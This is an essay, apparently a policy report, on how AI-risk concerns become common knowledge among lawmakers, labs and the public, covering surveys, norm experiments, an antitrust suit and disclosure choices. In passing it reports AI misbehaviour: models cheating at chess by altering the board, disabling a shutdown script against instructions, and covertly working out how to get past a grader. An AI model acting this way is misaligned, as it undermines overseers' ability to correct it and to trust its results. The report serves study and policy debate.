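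Lawmakers can have similar reasons for staying quiet. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that President Donald Trump has dismissed calls to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and that most Republicans have taken his side. A Republican senator who says nothing about AI risk may agree with Trump or may not want to fight him. Either way, she isn't waiting to learn how many colleagues share her concern, though fighting him might hurt her less if she had enough allies.

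Defenders of the argument can answer that common knowledge might change the payoffs. Suppose voters and lawmakers come to know that most of them want a slowdown, and so pass a law that takes 2 units from any lab that races. The lab that cares more about a lead now does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too. If the penalty is more than 3, it should slow down whatever the rival does. This works only if the authorities can detect racing, and a law in one country won't control what labs elsewhere do. But the answer is reasonable, and it implies that the people who most need common knowledge would be those who can pass the law.

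ControlAI's plan more or less follows this argument. Miotti and colleagues argue that governments rarely take bold positions independently and mostly follow what they hear from colleagues, advisers, families and the news. They expect officials to ignore calls for a ban on superintelligence if only a small faction makes them. They also expect little conflict of interest once people understand the danger, since almost nobody wants to die. The last expectation seems too optimistic, because people who accept that there is some risk of extinction can still disagree about how large it is, and those who think it is small have a great deal to lose from a ban.

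### Silence and disagreement among experts

ControlAI's experience mostly supports the claim that people would worry if they saw the evidence, rather than the claim that many are already worried. Miotti and colleagues report that most of the lawmakers they met had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them and had not heard of the Center for AI Safety's statement. These lawmakers had no fears to hide, so their silence didn't come from thinking they were alone. Somebody had to persuade them of the risk before any question about their colleagues' views could arise. The statement may have become common knowledge among people who follow AI closely, but evidently not among politicians.

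Miotti and colleagues claim that something more like pluralistic ignorance exists in the labs. They write that anyone who goes to a house party in the San Francisco Bay Area will meet lab researchers who worry about extinction and arrange much of their lives around it, but do not talk about it publicly. They also recall a Senate hearing at which a senator asked Altman whether he had been thinking of jobs when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman did not correct him and went on to talk about employment. These are anecdotes from campaigners, and researchers who discuss their worries with each other at parties already know they share them, so any ignorance would be among outsiders.

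Surveys suggest that experts also disagree sincerely. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. That is a surprisingly large share to be so worried about their own field, but on most wordings the majority gave a lower figure, so a campaign that told the public "the experts are secretly terrified" would misdescribe them.

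Researchers can still be wrong about what their colleagues think. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, asked 480 specialists in language technology for their own opinions and for their guesses about everyone else's. Respondents guessed that 47% of the field believed making systems bigger would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. 36% agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a disaster this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, so worry was common but not the majority view. Both surveys predate today's models, and the employee statement of July 2026 suggests that opinion inside the labs has since moved towards concern.

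Neither survey asked lawmakers or lab staff to guess how many of their colleagues support regulating AI, which is the most important evidence missing from the argument. The best comparison is probably climate policy. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, found that 66–80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that Americans guessed on average that only 37–43% did. So people can be very wrong about public support even after decades of debate. The same error about AI would be unsurprising, though the long history of organised opposition to climate policy might have caused the error there.

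The argument holds even if experts disagree. If two in five researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, they are numerous enough to act together, and each may underestimate the group's size. But making common knowledge the goal also means publishing unfavourable results. If a survey showed that fewer lawmakers were worried than the worried ones assumed, publishing it would create common knowledge that the cause was weak. A campaigner who would publish only favourable results is seeking support, and should describe the aim that way.

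### Private and public messages in a Mexican town

In 2013, the political scientist Eric Arias tested whether public communication could do more than reach the same people privately. He used a radio drama about violence against women in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico, where such violence was widespread. Kumar summarises the study in *How Media Influence Social Norms*.

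Arias and a local organisation produced a four-episode, 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The script condemned the violence and also said that the listeners' neighbours, the people of Quialana, believed that beating women was wrong.

The town had a loudspeaker on the roof of its town hall, but the ground is so steep that the sound did not reach some neighbourhoods clearly. Arias used this accident to create four groups:

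- Households within reach of the loudspeaker could hear the broadcast at home.
- Some of those households, chosen at random, also received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall.
- Outside the loudspeaker's reach, randomly chosen households received the drama on a CD. The staff who delivered it presented it as an exclusive preview and kept other copies out of sight.
- The remaining households outside its reach received nothing.

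The CD and the broadcast carried the same drama. But people who heard the broadcast knew their neighbours could hear it too, while those with a CD had no reason to think anyone else had one. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

The CD had no detectable effect compared with receiving nothing. People invited to the meeting differed from the CD group on almost every measure. They believed more strongly that the community saw the violence as a serious problem, by about 0.65 standard deviations. They were 16 percentage points more likely to say they would bring up a son to share the housework, and 20 points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. They were also 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group, the study's closest measure of actual behaviour. On an index of all the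 questions, the gap was 0.45 standard deviations. Households that could hear the loudspeaker but had no invitation also changed their beliefs, though the evidence for changes in their attitudes and actions was weaker.

The meeting group was also more pessimistic than the CD group about whether the next generation of men would abuse women less, by 0.42 to 0.48 standard deviations. Arias had not expected this. One explanation is that people learned from the drama how common the violence was, but not what they could do about it. Another is that they expected women to speak out and some men to respond with more violence. Kumar concludes that such campaigns should give people clear ways to act. Similarly, if a campaign about AI convinces everyone that everyone is afraid but gives them nothing to do, many may decide that the situation is hopeless.

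The study is less conclusive than it first appears. Arias randomised who got a CD and who got an invitation, but one group lived within the loudspeaker's reach and the other outside it, and the hills, not random assignment, determined which homes it reached. He found the two areas similar on a range of household characteristics, and got similar results when he used only homes within 300 metres of the town hall. But the study covers only one town, and only about a quarter of the invited households went to the meeting, although the rest could often hear the drama from home. People may also have told interviewers what they now thought their neighbours wanted to hear. That would be a partial success if the goal were to change a norm, but it would do little for AI safety if lawmakers changed only what they told pollsters.

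### Correcting beliefs about other people

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. About 87% privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most of them underestimated how many of the others did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their own session. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of those who weren't. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely to have applied for a job and had an interview.

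This supports the idea that people act differently when they learn that others share their views. It gives less support to the case for common knowledge, because the researchers gave out the figure privately. A man who received it knew that most of the others agreed with him, but had no reason to think they had learned the same about him. That was evidently enough, perhaps because he only needed to stop fearing his neighbours' disapproval, and did not need them to act. Similarly, a well-designed private survey might be enough for a lawmaker who only fears looking eccentric, but probably not for one who needs thirty colleagues to speak with her.

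Learning that others will act can also make people less likely to act. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked Hong Kong university students whether they planned to attend a pro-democracy march and how many other students they expected to go. The day before the march, they told some of them the true number of students planning to attend. Students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They may have felt they were no longer needed. A lab or a government could likewise reason that if everyone else is being careful about AI safety, its own caution makes little difference, and it could take the lead by being less careful.

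Legislatures differ from all these settings. Their members are few, know each other and vote in public, so a private belief can become common knowledge in an afternoon. But they also answer to party leaders, and a vote puts more at risk for them than signing a petition did in Oaxaca. Companies differ even more. A man in Riyadh gave up almost nothing by signing the form, while a frontier lab that slows down might give up billions of dollars. The experiments make it plausible that public messages change what people say and what small risks they take, but they give little reason to expect that a company will give up a commercial lead because it learns what its rivals believe.

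### When assurances between companies look like a cartel

Companies also face a legal problem, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Several companies may each decide to slow down for their own reasons, but they may not simply agree to do so. Hesitant labs would need to exchange public assurances in order to move together, and such an exchange can look a lot like an agreement.

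On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, and quotes its description of a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The case is unusual because it has no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

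The alleged proposal was an essay that Amodei published on 12 September, in which he called for the industry to slow down together. Huamani reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Stan reports that a day later OpenAI's policy chief said joint work with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

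These are allegations, and saying in public that AI is dangerous is not an agreement to do anything. But the case shows why conditional pledges, which would help lawmakers, could be legally risky for companies. Sixty lawmakers can safely give an organiser their signatures on condition that thirty others sign. If four competitors promised to slow their products on similar terms, they would create evidence for a suit like this one.

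Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even where these were clearly beneficial. It is less clear whether labs need special relief from antitrust law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that they have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes already offer some protection for joint safety work.

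Officials in Washington were suspicious of the request. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies could be sincere in asking for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration called the effort "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry outside government made similar complaints. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

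The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from a panel of antitrust experts with varied politics. The most common view was that Congress should not legislate an antitrust exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One respondent saw a deeper difficulty in a 1978 case, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. On that reading, the labs could not defend a slowdown just by showing that it made everyone safer.

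The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for rules or even an exemption. This makes it legally safer for labs to raise their worries with governments than with each other. But the complaint also cites the employees' statement of July 2026, which was a request to the US government, as an early sign of coordination. If a court allowed this, company lawyers would have good reason to tell staff not to sign similar statements.

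## Choosing an audience and a credible speaker

Antitrust law gives labs a reason to take their worries to governments rather than to each other. Other organisations can choose their audience more freely. Some write mainly for researchers, some for officials and some for the general public, and most have explained why.

### A lab that reports on its own models

A red team tests a system by looking for ways to make it do harm. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, red teams sit close to the security and research staff. *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team instead belonged to the policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark. Its roughly 15 researchers were assigned both to test models and to publicise their findings. Logan Graham, who led the team, said he knew of no other group with the job of finding such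 risks as fast as possible and "telling the world about them".

The team took different findings to different people. In August 2025 one of its researchers, Keane Lucas, told DEF CON, the world's largest hacker convention, that Anthropic's model Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. He also described its failures, such as making up the secret codes that contestants must steal to prove they have broken in. Lucas wanted defenders to start using the same tools, and many people in the audience could do so. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to find out whether the models could leak nuclear secrets. Other results mattered most inside the company, where the team's tests led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping anyone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

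In March 2026 Anthropic merged the team with its researchers on the economy and society to form the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. It started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. In its launch statement, Anthropic said the institute's goal was "to tell the world what we're learning" and that the institute can use information only the builders of frontier systems have.

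The research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May includes one promise of this kind that bears directly on catastrophic risk. The institute will report how much AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work, and what might follow if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the institute "part research arm, part early-warning system". Much of the agenda, however, concerns jobs, wages and how people use AI.

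The merger also separated these researchers from Anthropic's lobbyists. A Public Policy team under someone else now handles questions where the company already has a firm position, such as export controls. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, had told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. The new structure should help with those incentives, although Anthropic still pays both groups.

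### Evaluators, demonstrators and campaigners

METR publishes evidence for the public, governments and companies. It describes two ways the world could lose control of AI by accident: decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it but fail to coordinate. A published measurement can directly help decision-makers see the danger, but coordination often requires common knowledge as well.

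Apollo Research's policy work mainly addresses governments and international organisations. The organisation wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) because policymakers had no shared understanding of "loss of control", though the term had appeared in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Lawmakers who use the phrase for different dangers could easily think they agree when they don't. Lewis's version of common knowledge needs shared background such as an agreed definition.

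Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, runs experiments that officials can grasp quickly. It had OpenAI's o1 play chess against a very strong chess program, and the model tried to win by altering the board or disabling its opponent. In other tests, some models disabled a script that was meant to shut them down, even when explicitly told not to. Palisade reports in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it briefed dozens of policymakers in a year and that Representative Scott Perry cited its findings in a House hearing. It also shows officials work by METR and Apollo, because many central results had not reached Washington.

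Palisade concedes that experiments like these mostly show that a model *can* behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Its next big project studies whether AI systems can copy themselves and pay for their own computing. Palisade gives technical reasons for this choice, but also notes that policymakers find the risk concrete. Choosing a concrete risk is a sensible way to be understood, though the dangers that are easiest to picture may not be the largest.

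The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its audience more than any of the others. After about two decades of technical research, it decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) set out a new plan to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, since some policymakers cannot judge the arguments themselves, and the public, since elected politicians want to please voters. It does not expect to win over a large majority of AI experts.

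MIRI chose to be blunt because it believes a diluted message could never motivate the drastic measures it wants, and it accepts that some people will stop inviting it. It also chose not to build demonstrations, because it thinks the most worrying abilities can't be shown until it is too late. Palisade is betting that they can be shown in time. If MIRI is right, sceptics will always be able to say that the latest experiment looks tame, and the case for acting early will depend on arguments and on how much people trust whoever makes them.

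In 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but that it was not yet clear how much action would follow. MIRI budgeted about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research in 2026. It planned to make less new material and to help other people warn their own followers about AI risk, because people seemed more receptive when they heard about it from someone they already trusted.

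The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, writes detailed scenarios and names a broad audience of policymakers, AI companies, entrepreneurs, safety researchers and the general public. Its *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to the scenario's website in a few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A public document can therefore reach an official who would be very hard to brief, although Vance's reading it doesn't show that he changed any policy. The 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the narrower purpose of illustrating the group's recommendation to US policymakers.

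### Which audience should come first

The argument for going to researchers first is that they can find mistakes before anyone acts on them. Transformer corrected its story about o1 a day after publishing it, but by then other outlets had picked up the finding. Officials who can't assess a result will also ask researchers about it, so a result the field rejects will have little influence on them. Most of MIRI's material is now for beginners, but it still talks to technical people because it wants to put its own arguments "on trial".

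Checking takes time, though. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers therefore post their work online and get comments from people they know. This is quick, but people who share the same assumptions are likely to miss the same errors, so going to researchers first protects against mistakes only if some of them are outsiders.

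In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that researchers are no longer worth persuading, because nearly all who care have made up their minds and another alarming paper won't move them. A commenter on the essay disagrees, saying that researchers revise their views all the time and that doubters have a point, because the experiments so far differ from the real danger in several ways. The statement that 1,224 lab employees signed in July 2026 is also some evidence against Ruthenis's view, although many of them may have been worried all along.

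Officials can act, and relatively few of them have much influence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues that well-known safety measures go unused because the people who write and enforce AI policy do not believe in the danger. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. ControlAI reports much the same. If this is right, a few dozen people could hold most of those conversations within a year or two.

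These are guesses by people who brief officials for a living, but the essay also gives some counts. About 40 members of the US Congress (7%) have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), up from a handful in early 2023. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

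Another of the essay's counts was less reliable. Its author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter used an AI model to read every submission and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. The author agreed that his search had been too narrow, but replied that only about ten submissions described a threat to humanity's existence.

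Ruthenis would address the public because, he argues, most people have no fixed opinion about AI catastrophe, and politicians would have to respond if enough of them became worried. A professional policy advocate, replying to the CeSIA essay, similarly argued that American lawmakers care about money and votes, and that safety groups are going to lose on money. Another commenter argued that public pressure also shapes what policymakers believe. The essay's author replied that this link is loose and slow, and that a round table or a direct conversation can often reach the relevant people far faster. Both could be right, since a minister may understand the danger after one meeting and still do nothing until voters care.

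But the public's main worries differ from the campaigners'. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll. The article argues for building a coalition around jobs, children and data centres, and bringing up extinction later. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a coalition would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it had to compromise. He thinks that the field's main assets are its expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

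Podcast remarks meant for a sympathetic audience can also reach senators. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he had told a sympathetic podcast audience that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

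The right audience depends largely on what needs to happen next. If a new measurement might be wrong, outside researchers should check it first, because withdrawing a false alarm is difficult and damages trust. A well-checked result about a gap in the law can go straight to the officials who could close it. If lawmakers are already worried but are waiting for each other to act, the research needs to be presented publicly.

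### A field that writes for itself

Transformer's article on "normies" says that the AI safety field is "mostly talking to itself". In an earlier survey about the community's big mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts mainly complained that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. The CeSIA essay blames status and funding, which reward a clever new paper more than a fourth meeting with the same civil servant, even though people rarely change their minds the first time they hear something.

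The figure critics quote most is about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. It comes from a 2025 estimate by the Center for AI Policy, which counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance. The count excludes technical safety researchers, so it does not describe AI safety as a whole. The center was also an advocacy group that had struggled to get funding, so it had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the gap is too large for moderate errors to close.

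The right ratio of researchers to advocates is harder to determine. The CeSIA essay suggests one researcher per advocate, or perhaps three advocates per researcher, but calls this a rough calculation. Every advocate can use the same good experiment, as nearly all did with Apollo's scheming paper, so a field might reasonably employ more people to look for results than to spread them. The essay's author seems to accept that one experiment can be reused widely, since he shows the same Anthropic experiment on misbehaving agents in all his presentations to policymakers. The case for employing more researchers is weaker when no advocate uses their papers.

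Other commenters questioned whether advocacy can do as much as the essay suggests. One doubted that existing safety practices would be enough even if every lab adopted them, which would mean the field still needs research. The policy advocate pointed out that some messages put some audiences off, so studying audiences makes each hour of advocacy more useful. Publicity has also backfired before. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the danger, but according to Transformer it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

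Evaluators have begun to ask similar questions about their own work. *Measuring is not enough anymore* is by someone who built one of the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI agents can complete. The author is less proud of that work now, after seeing how people read research on general capabilities. The author also believes labs are deliberately trying to score higher on METR's graph, though the argument doesn't depend on this. METR meant to warn people, but developers read the graph too, and they may have made more practical use of it than anyone else.

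Addressing outsiders more often won't help much if speakers leave out what they believe. According to the CeSIA essay, almost every think tank whose staff talk freely about existential risk in private obscures it in public. Around ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI, named no specific risk in their joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would otherwise dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA declined to sign it. MIRI likewise reports that many people at more cautious organisations agree with it in private.

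Both accounts come from groups that want others to speak up. But if the accounts are right, people who want to make the risk common knowledge are engaging in preference falsification by appearing calmer to officials than they are, and each cautious group makes it harder for the next to be frank.

### Sincerity and truth

A speaker is credible to an audience if the audience has good reason to treat what she says as evidence. When the head of a lab warns that AI could kill everyone, people tend to argue about whether he means it. Whether the warning is true is a separate question that needs its own evidence, since he could mean it and be wrong, or be exaggerating to impress investors and turn out to be right.

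Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a listener's mind about sincerity. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a listener thinks it 50% likely that a speaker sincerely believes AI is dangerous. The speaker then gives an interview saying so. This costs her nothing, so 90% of sincere speakers would do it, but so would 60% of insincere ones. The chance that she is sincere is now

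0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

Now suppose that she instead gives up something valuable, for example by delaying a profitable product. Only 30% of sincere speakers would go that far, but just 3% of insincere ones would. The chance becomes

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 91%.

Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is persuasive because sincere speakers are ten times as likely as insincere ones to do it, but only one and a half times as likely to give the interview. The size of the sacrifice matters less than who would be willing to make it. OpenAI's pause in training in July 2026 was presumably expensive, but its agents had just hacked other companies, and a firm that cared only about its legal liability might have paused too. A resignation over AI risk, like Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, is usually more informative, unless the person is leaving for a better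 job.

The absence of a costly signal is much weaker evidence than its presence. In the example, 70% of sincere speakers would not delay the product, so if the speaker doesn't delay it, the chance that she is sincere falls only from 50% to 42%.

To judge whether AI is dangerous, the listener also needs to know how reliable the speaker's beliefs are. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Someone in the speaker's position has a 90% chance of coming to believe in the danger if it is real, and a 40% chance if it isn't. Overall, half of such people would believe in it, matching the 50% above. If the listener knew for certain that the speaker believed in the danger, he should think it 36% likely to be real. If he knew that she didn't, he should think it 4% likely. Averaging these two figures, weighted by the chance that she is sincere, gives the middle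 column of the table.

| | Chance that the speaker is sincere | Chance that the danger is real | The same, if her beliefs don't track the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| After a cheap warning | 60% | 23% | 20% |
| After a costly warning | 91% | 33% | 20% |

Even after the warning that required a sacrifice, the danger is still more likely to be imaginary than real. In the last column, the speaker is equally likely to believe in the danger whether or not it exists, perhaps because everyone she knows believes in it. Her sacrifice then proves only that she is sincere. To judge the danger from AI, a listener has to ask what the speaker has seen and whether anyone else has checked it.

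### Warnings that may be good for business

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Dario Amodei of regulatory capture. According to Goldman, Huang claims Amodei uses talk of danger to scare lawmakers into passing rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals. Ruthenis, who is worried about extinction, suspects that labs overstate how close they are to superhuman AI to attract investors. Transformer's article on insularity describes "safety-washing", in which a company warns that AI could be catastrophic and then presents itself as the responsible firm that must build it first.

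After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, ministerial staff kept asking CeSIA's head whether it was just hype. He told them that Anthropic was very good at marketing and had somewhat inflated the model's abilities, but that the trend was real.

Yann LeCun, who was chief scientist at Meta's main AI research lab when Goldman wrote, criticized the argument for catastrophic risk rather than anyone's motives. He argued that catastrophic risks are overblown and that models at the time were "dumber than a cat". Tests can provide evidence for or against this claim about AI. The comparison now looks wrong given what models can do, though a model can be very capable without posing a catastrophic risk.

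Amodei called Huang's accusation "an outrageous lie". Clark told Goldman that the Frontier Red Team's main purpose is to learn about safety, but that Anthropic does expect the work to lead to a far larger market for AI. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department official, said that in her experience, companies that put safety at the centre of their strategy help to shape the rules and gain access to the most valuable government work.

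So the warnings probably do help Anthropic's business, at least in some markets, but its staff can still believe them. A warning that also serves a company's profits is weak evidence of sincerity, though not evidence of insincerity. If a company would have issued a warning whatever its staff believed, a listener should ignore the warning and keep her previous estimate of the danger. Huang has interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that Anthropic wants export controls to restrict. Neither his motives nor Amodei's are much evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

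Specific bad news that a lab publishes about its own models deserves more weight than a general warning. A statement that AI might one day end the world may well be good advertising, but a report that the company's own model deceived its testers last month is more likely to worry customers and regulators. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications before publication. Another former researcher said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If all talk of danger helped sales, OpenAI would have had no reason to hold any of it back.

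Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Goldman that the real test is whether Anthropic will put its business second when its policy team raises a legitimate national security concern. He thought nobody could know the answer in 2025, partly because the company might have different leaders by the time the test came.

### Speakers with less to sell

An independent speaker lacks the most obvious motive to misstate the risk, which is a financial stake in selling AI. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, although it uses substantial free access to their models. MIRI has no AI product to sell, and it spent far more on producing and promoting its book than it earned from it. But both depend on donors who already worry about AI, so they might find it harder to raise money if they concluded that the danger was small.

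These organisations are also closely connected. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and much of the field's funding comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article also quotes a group of researchers who argue that a small, tight-knit set of people produced most studies of scheming, and that people who fear rogue AI may be prone to see it in ambiguous results.

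In the Bayesian example, a listener who is certain that one speaker believes in the danger should think it 36% likely to be real. That probability rises to 56% if a second speaker reached the same belief from separate evidence, but stays at 36% if the second speaker trusted the first, even when the two represent different organisations.

MIRI tried to reach beyond its usual audience by collecting endorsements for its book from a retired three-star general, several former directors at the National Security Council and the economist Ben Bernanke. People who would ignore a Berkeley nonprofit may listen to endorsers like these. But someone who was persuaded by the book adds little new evidence for its claims, and less than a speaker who has tested the models or seen a company's internal records.

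Outsiders usually need a lab's cooperation for that. The Anthropic Institute has promised to report how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and readers would have reason to question a figure that came from Anthropic alone. METR has since published an independent assessment of that acceleration as of October 2026, and some of its staff now work inside the company. They can check Anthropic's account in a way that no campaigner or professor could, but only because Anthropic gave them access.

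## What is published, shared with governments or withheld

The terms under which METR's staff work inside Anthropic also limit what they can tell outsiders. Someone with a finding can publish all or part of it, tell a government in confidence, or say nothing. The choice affects how many people learn of the finding and whether they can assume that others know it too.

### Five degrees of disclosure

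| Form of disclosure | Who learns the finding | What people know about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Open paper with methods and data | Anyone, and specialists can rerun the work | Specialists know that their colleagues can check the same material |
| System card | Anyone who reads far enough | Everyone knows the document exists, but not who has read which part |
| Redacted report | The public sees most of it, and an evaluator may see the rest | Readers know that something is missing, and sometimes who has seen it |
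| Confidential notice to a government | A few officials | The lab and the officials have common knowledge, but legislators may not know there was a notice |
| Silence | The lab's own staff | Outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to know |

An open paper usually has few readers, but they can rely on each other to check it. A researcher who reads it knows that her rivals can rerun the experiment and would like to find a mistake. If nobody has found one after a year, she has a reason to trust the result, and she knows that other specialists have the same reason.

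A system card is just as public, but its findings are much harder to treat as common knowledge. On page 139 of its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described signs inside the model that it was working out how to get past an automatic grader, though its written reasoning didn't mention this. The newsletter writer akulakov thought this should change how people think about monitoring AI, but called it one finding among hundreds. Reporters sometimes make one result from a card famous, as they did with the card for Claude Opus 4, but a lab can't count on that and may not want it.

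Redactions do less damage when somebody independent has seen the whole text. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with models automating AI research, and later published an updated review alongside the original, explaining the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what its staff saw beyond the public text: five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that rest on this material.

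A confidential notice can give a lab and an agency common knowledge in a single meeting, because each side knows what the other heard. But it doesn't inform anyone outside the meeting, including most of the legislators who would have to pass a law. In August 2026 the White House briefed a handful of technology companies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish the specifics. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

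Silence can also be informative if people know there was information to share. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods tend to reveal it, because buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays quiet. The argument fails when buyers don't know whether the seller has any information to reveal.

Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous ability, that a test detects it perfectly, and that a lab publishes every clean result and hides every bad one. If readers know that the lab ran the test, they can infer from its silence that the model is dangerous. If they think it only 50% likely that the lab ran the test, they should expect silence in 60% of cases (50% with no test and 10% with a bad result). The model is dangerous in a third of those cases (0.2 / 0.6), so silence raises their estimate only from 20% to 33%.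 Readers could therefore infer far more from silence if a rule made labs list the tests they ran, even if the results stayed confidential.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the US government and others that it would publish one for models of this kind. The report appeared about three weeks later, and until then outsiders could not tell whether it was missing because the results were bad or because it was late.

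### How a result becomes a common reference

To coordinate on a finding, people need a name for it that others will recognise. When Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September 2026, he could mention "the Hugging Face incident" and expect everyone in Congress who followed AI to know what he meant. However, a finding with a recognised name may still be false, and people may remember the name long after they have forgotten the finding's original qualifications.

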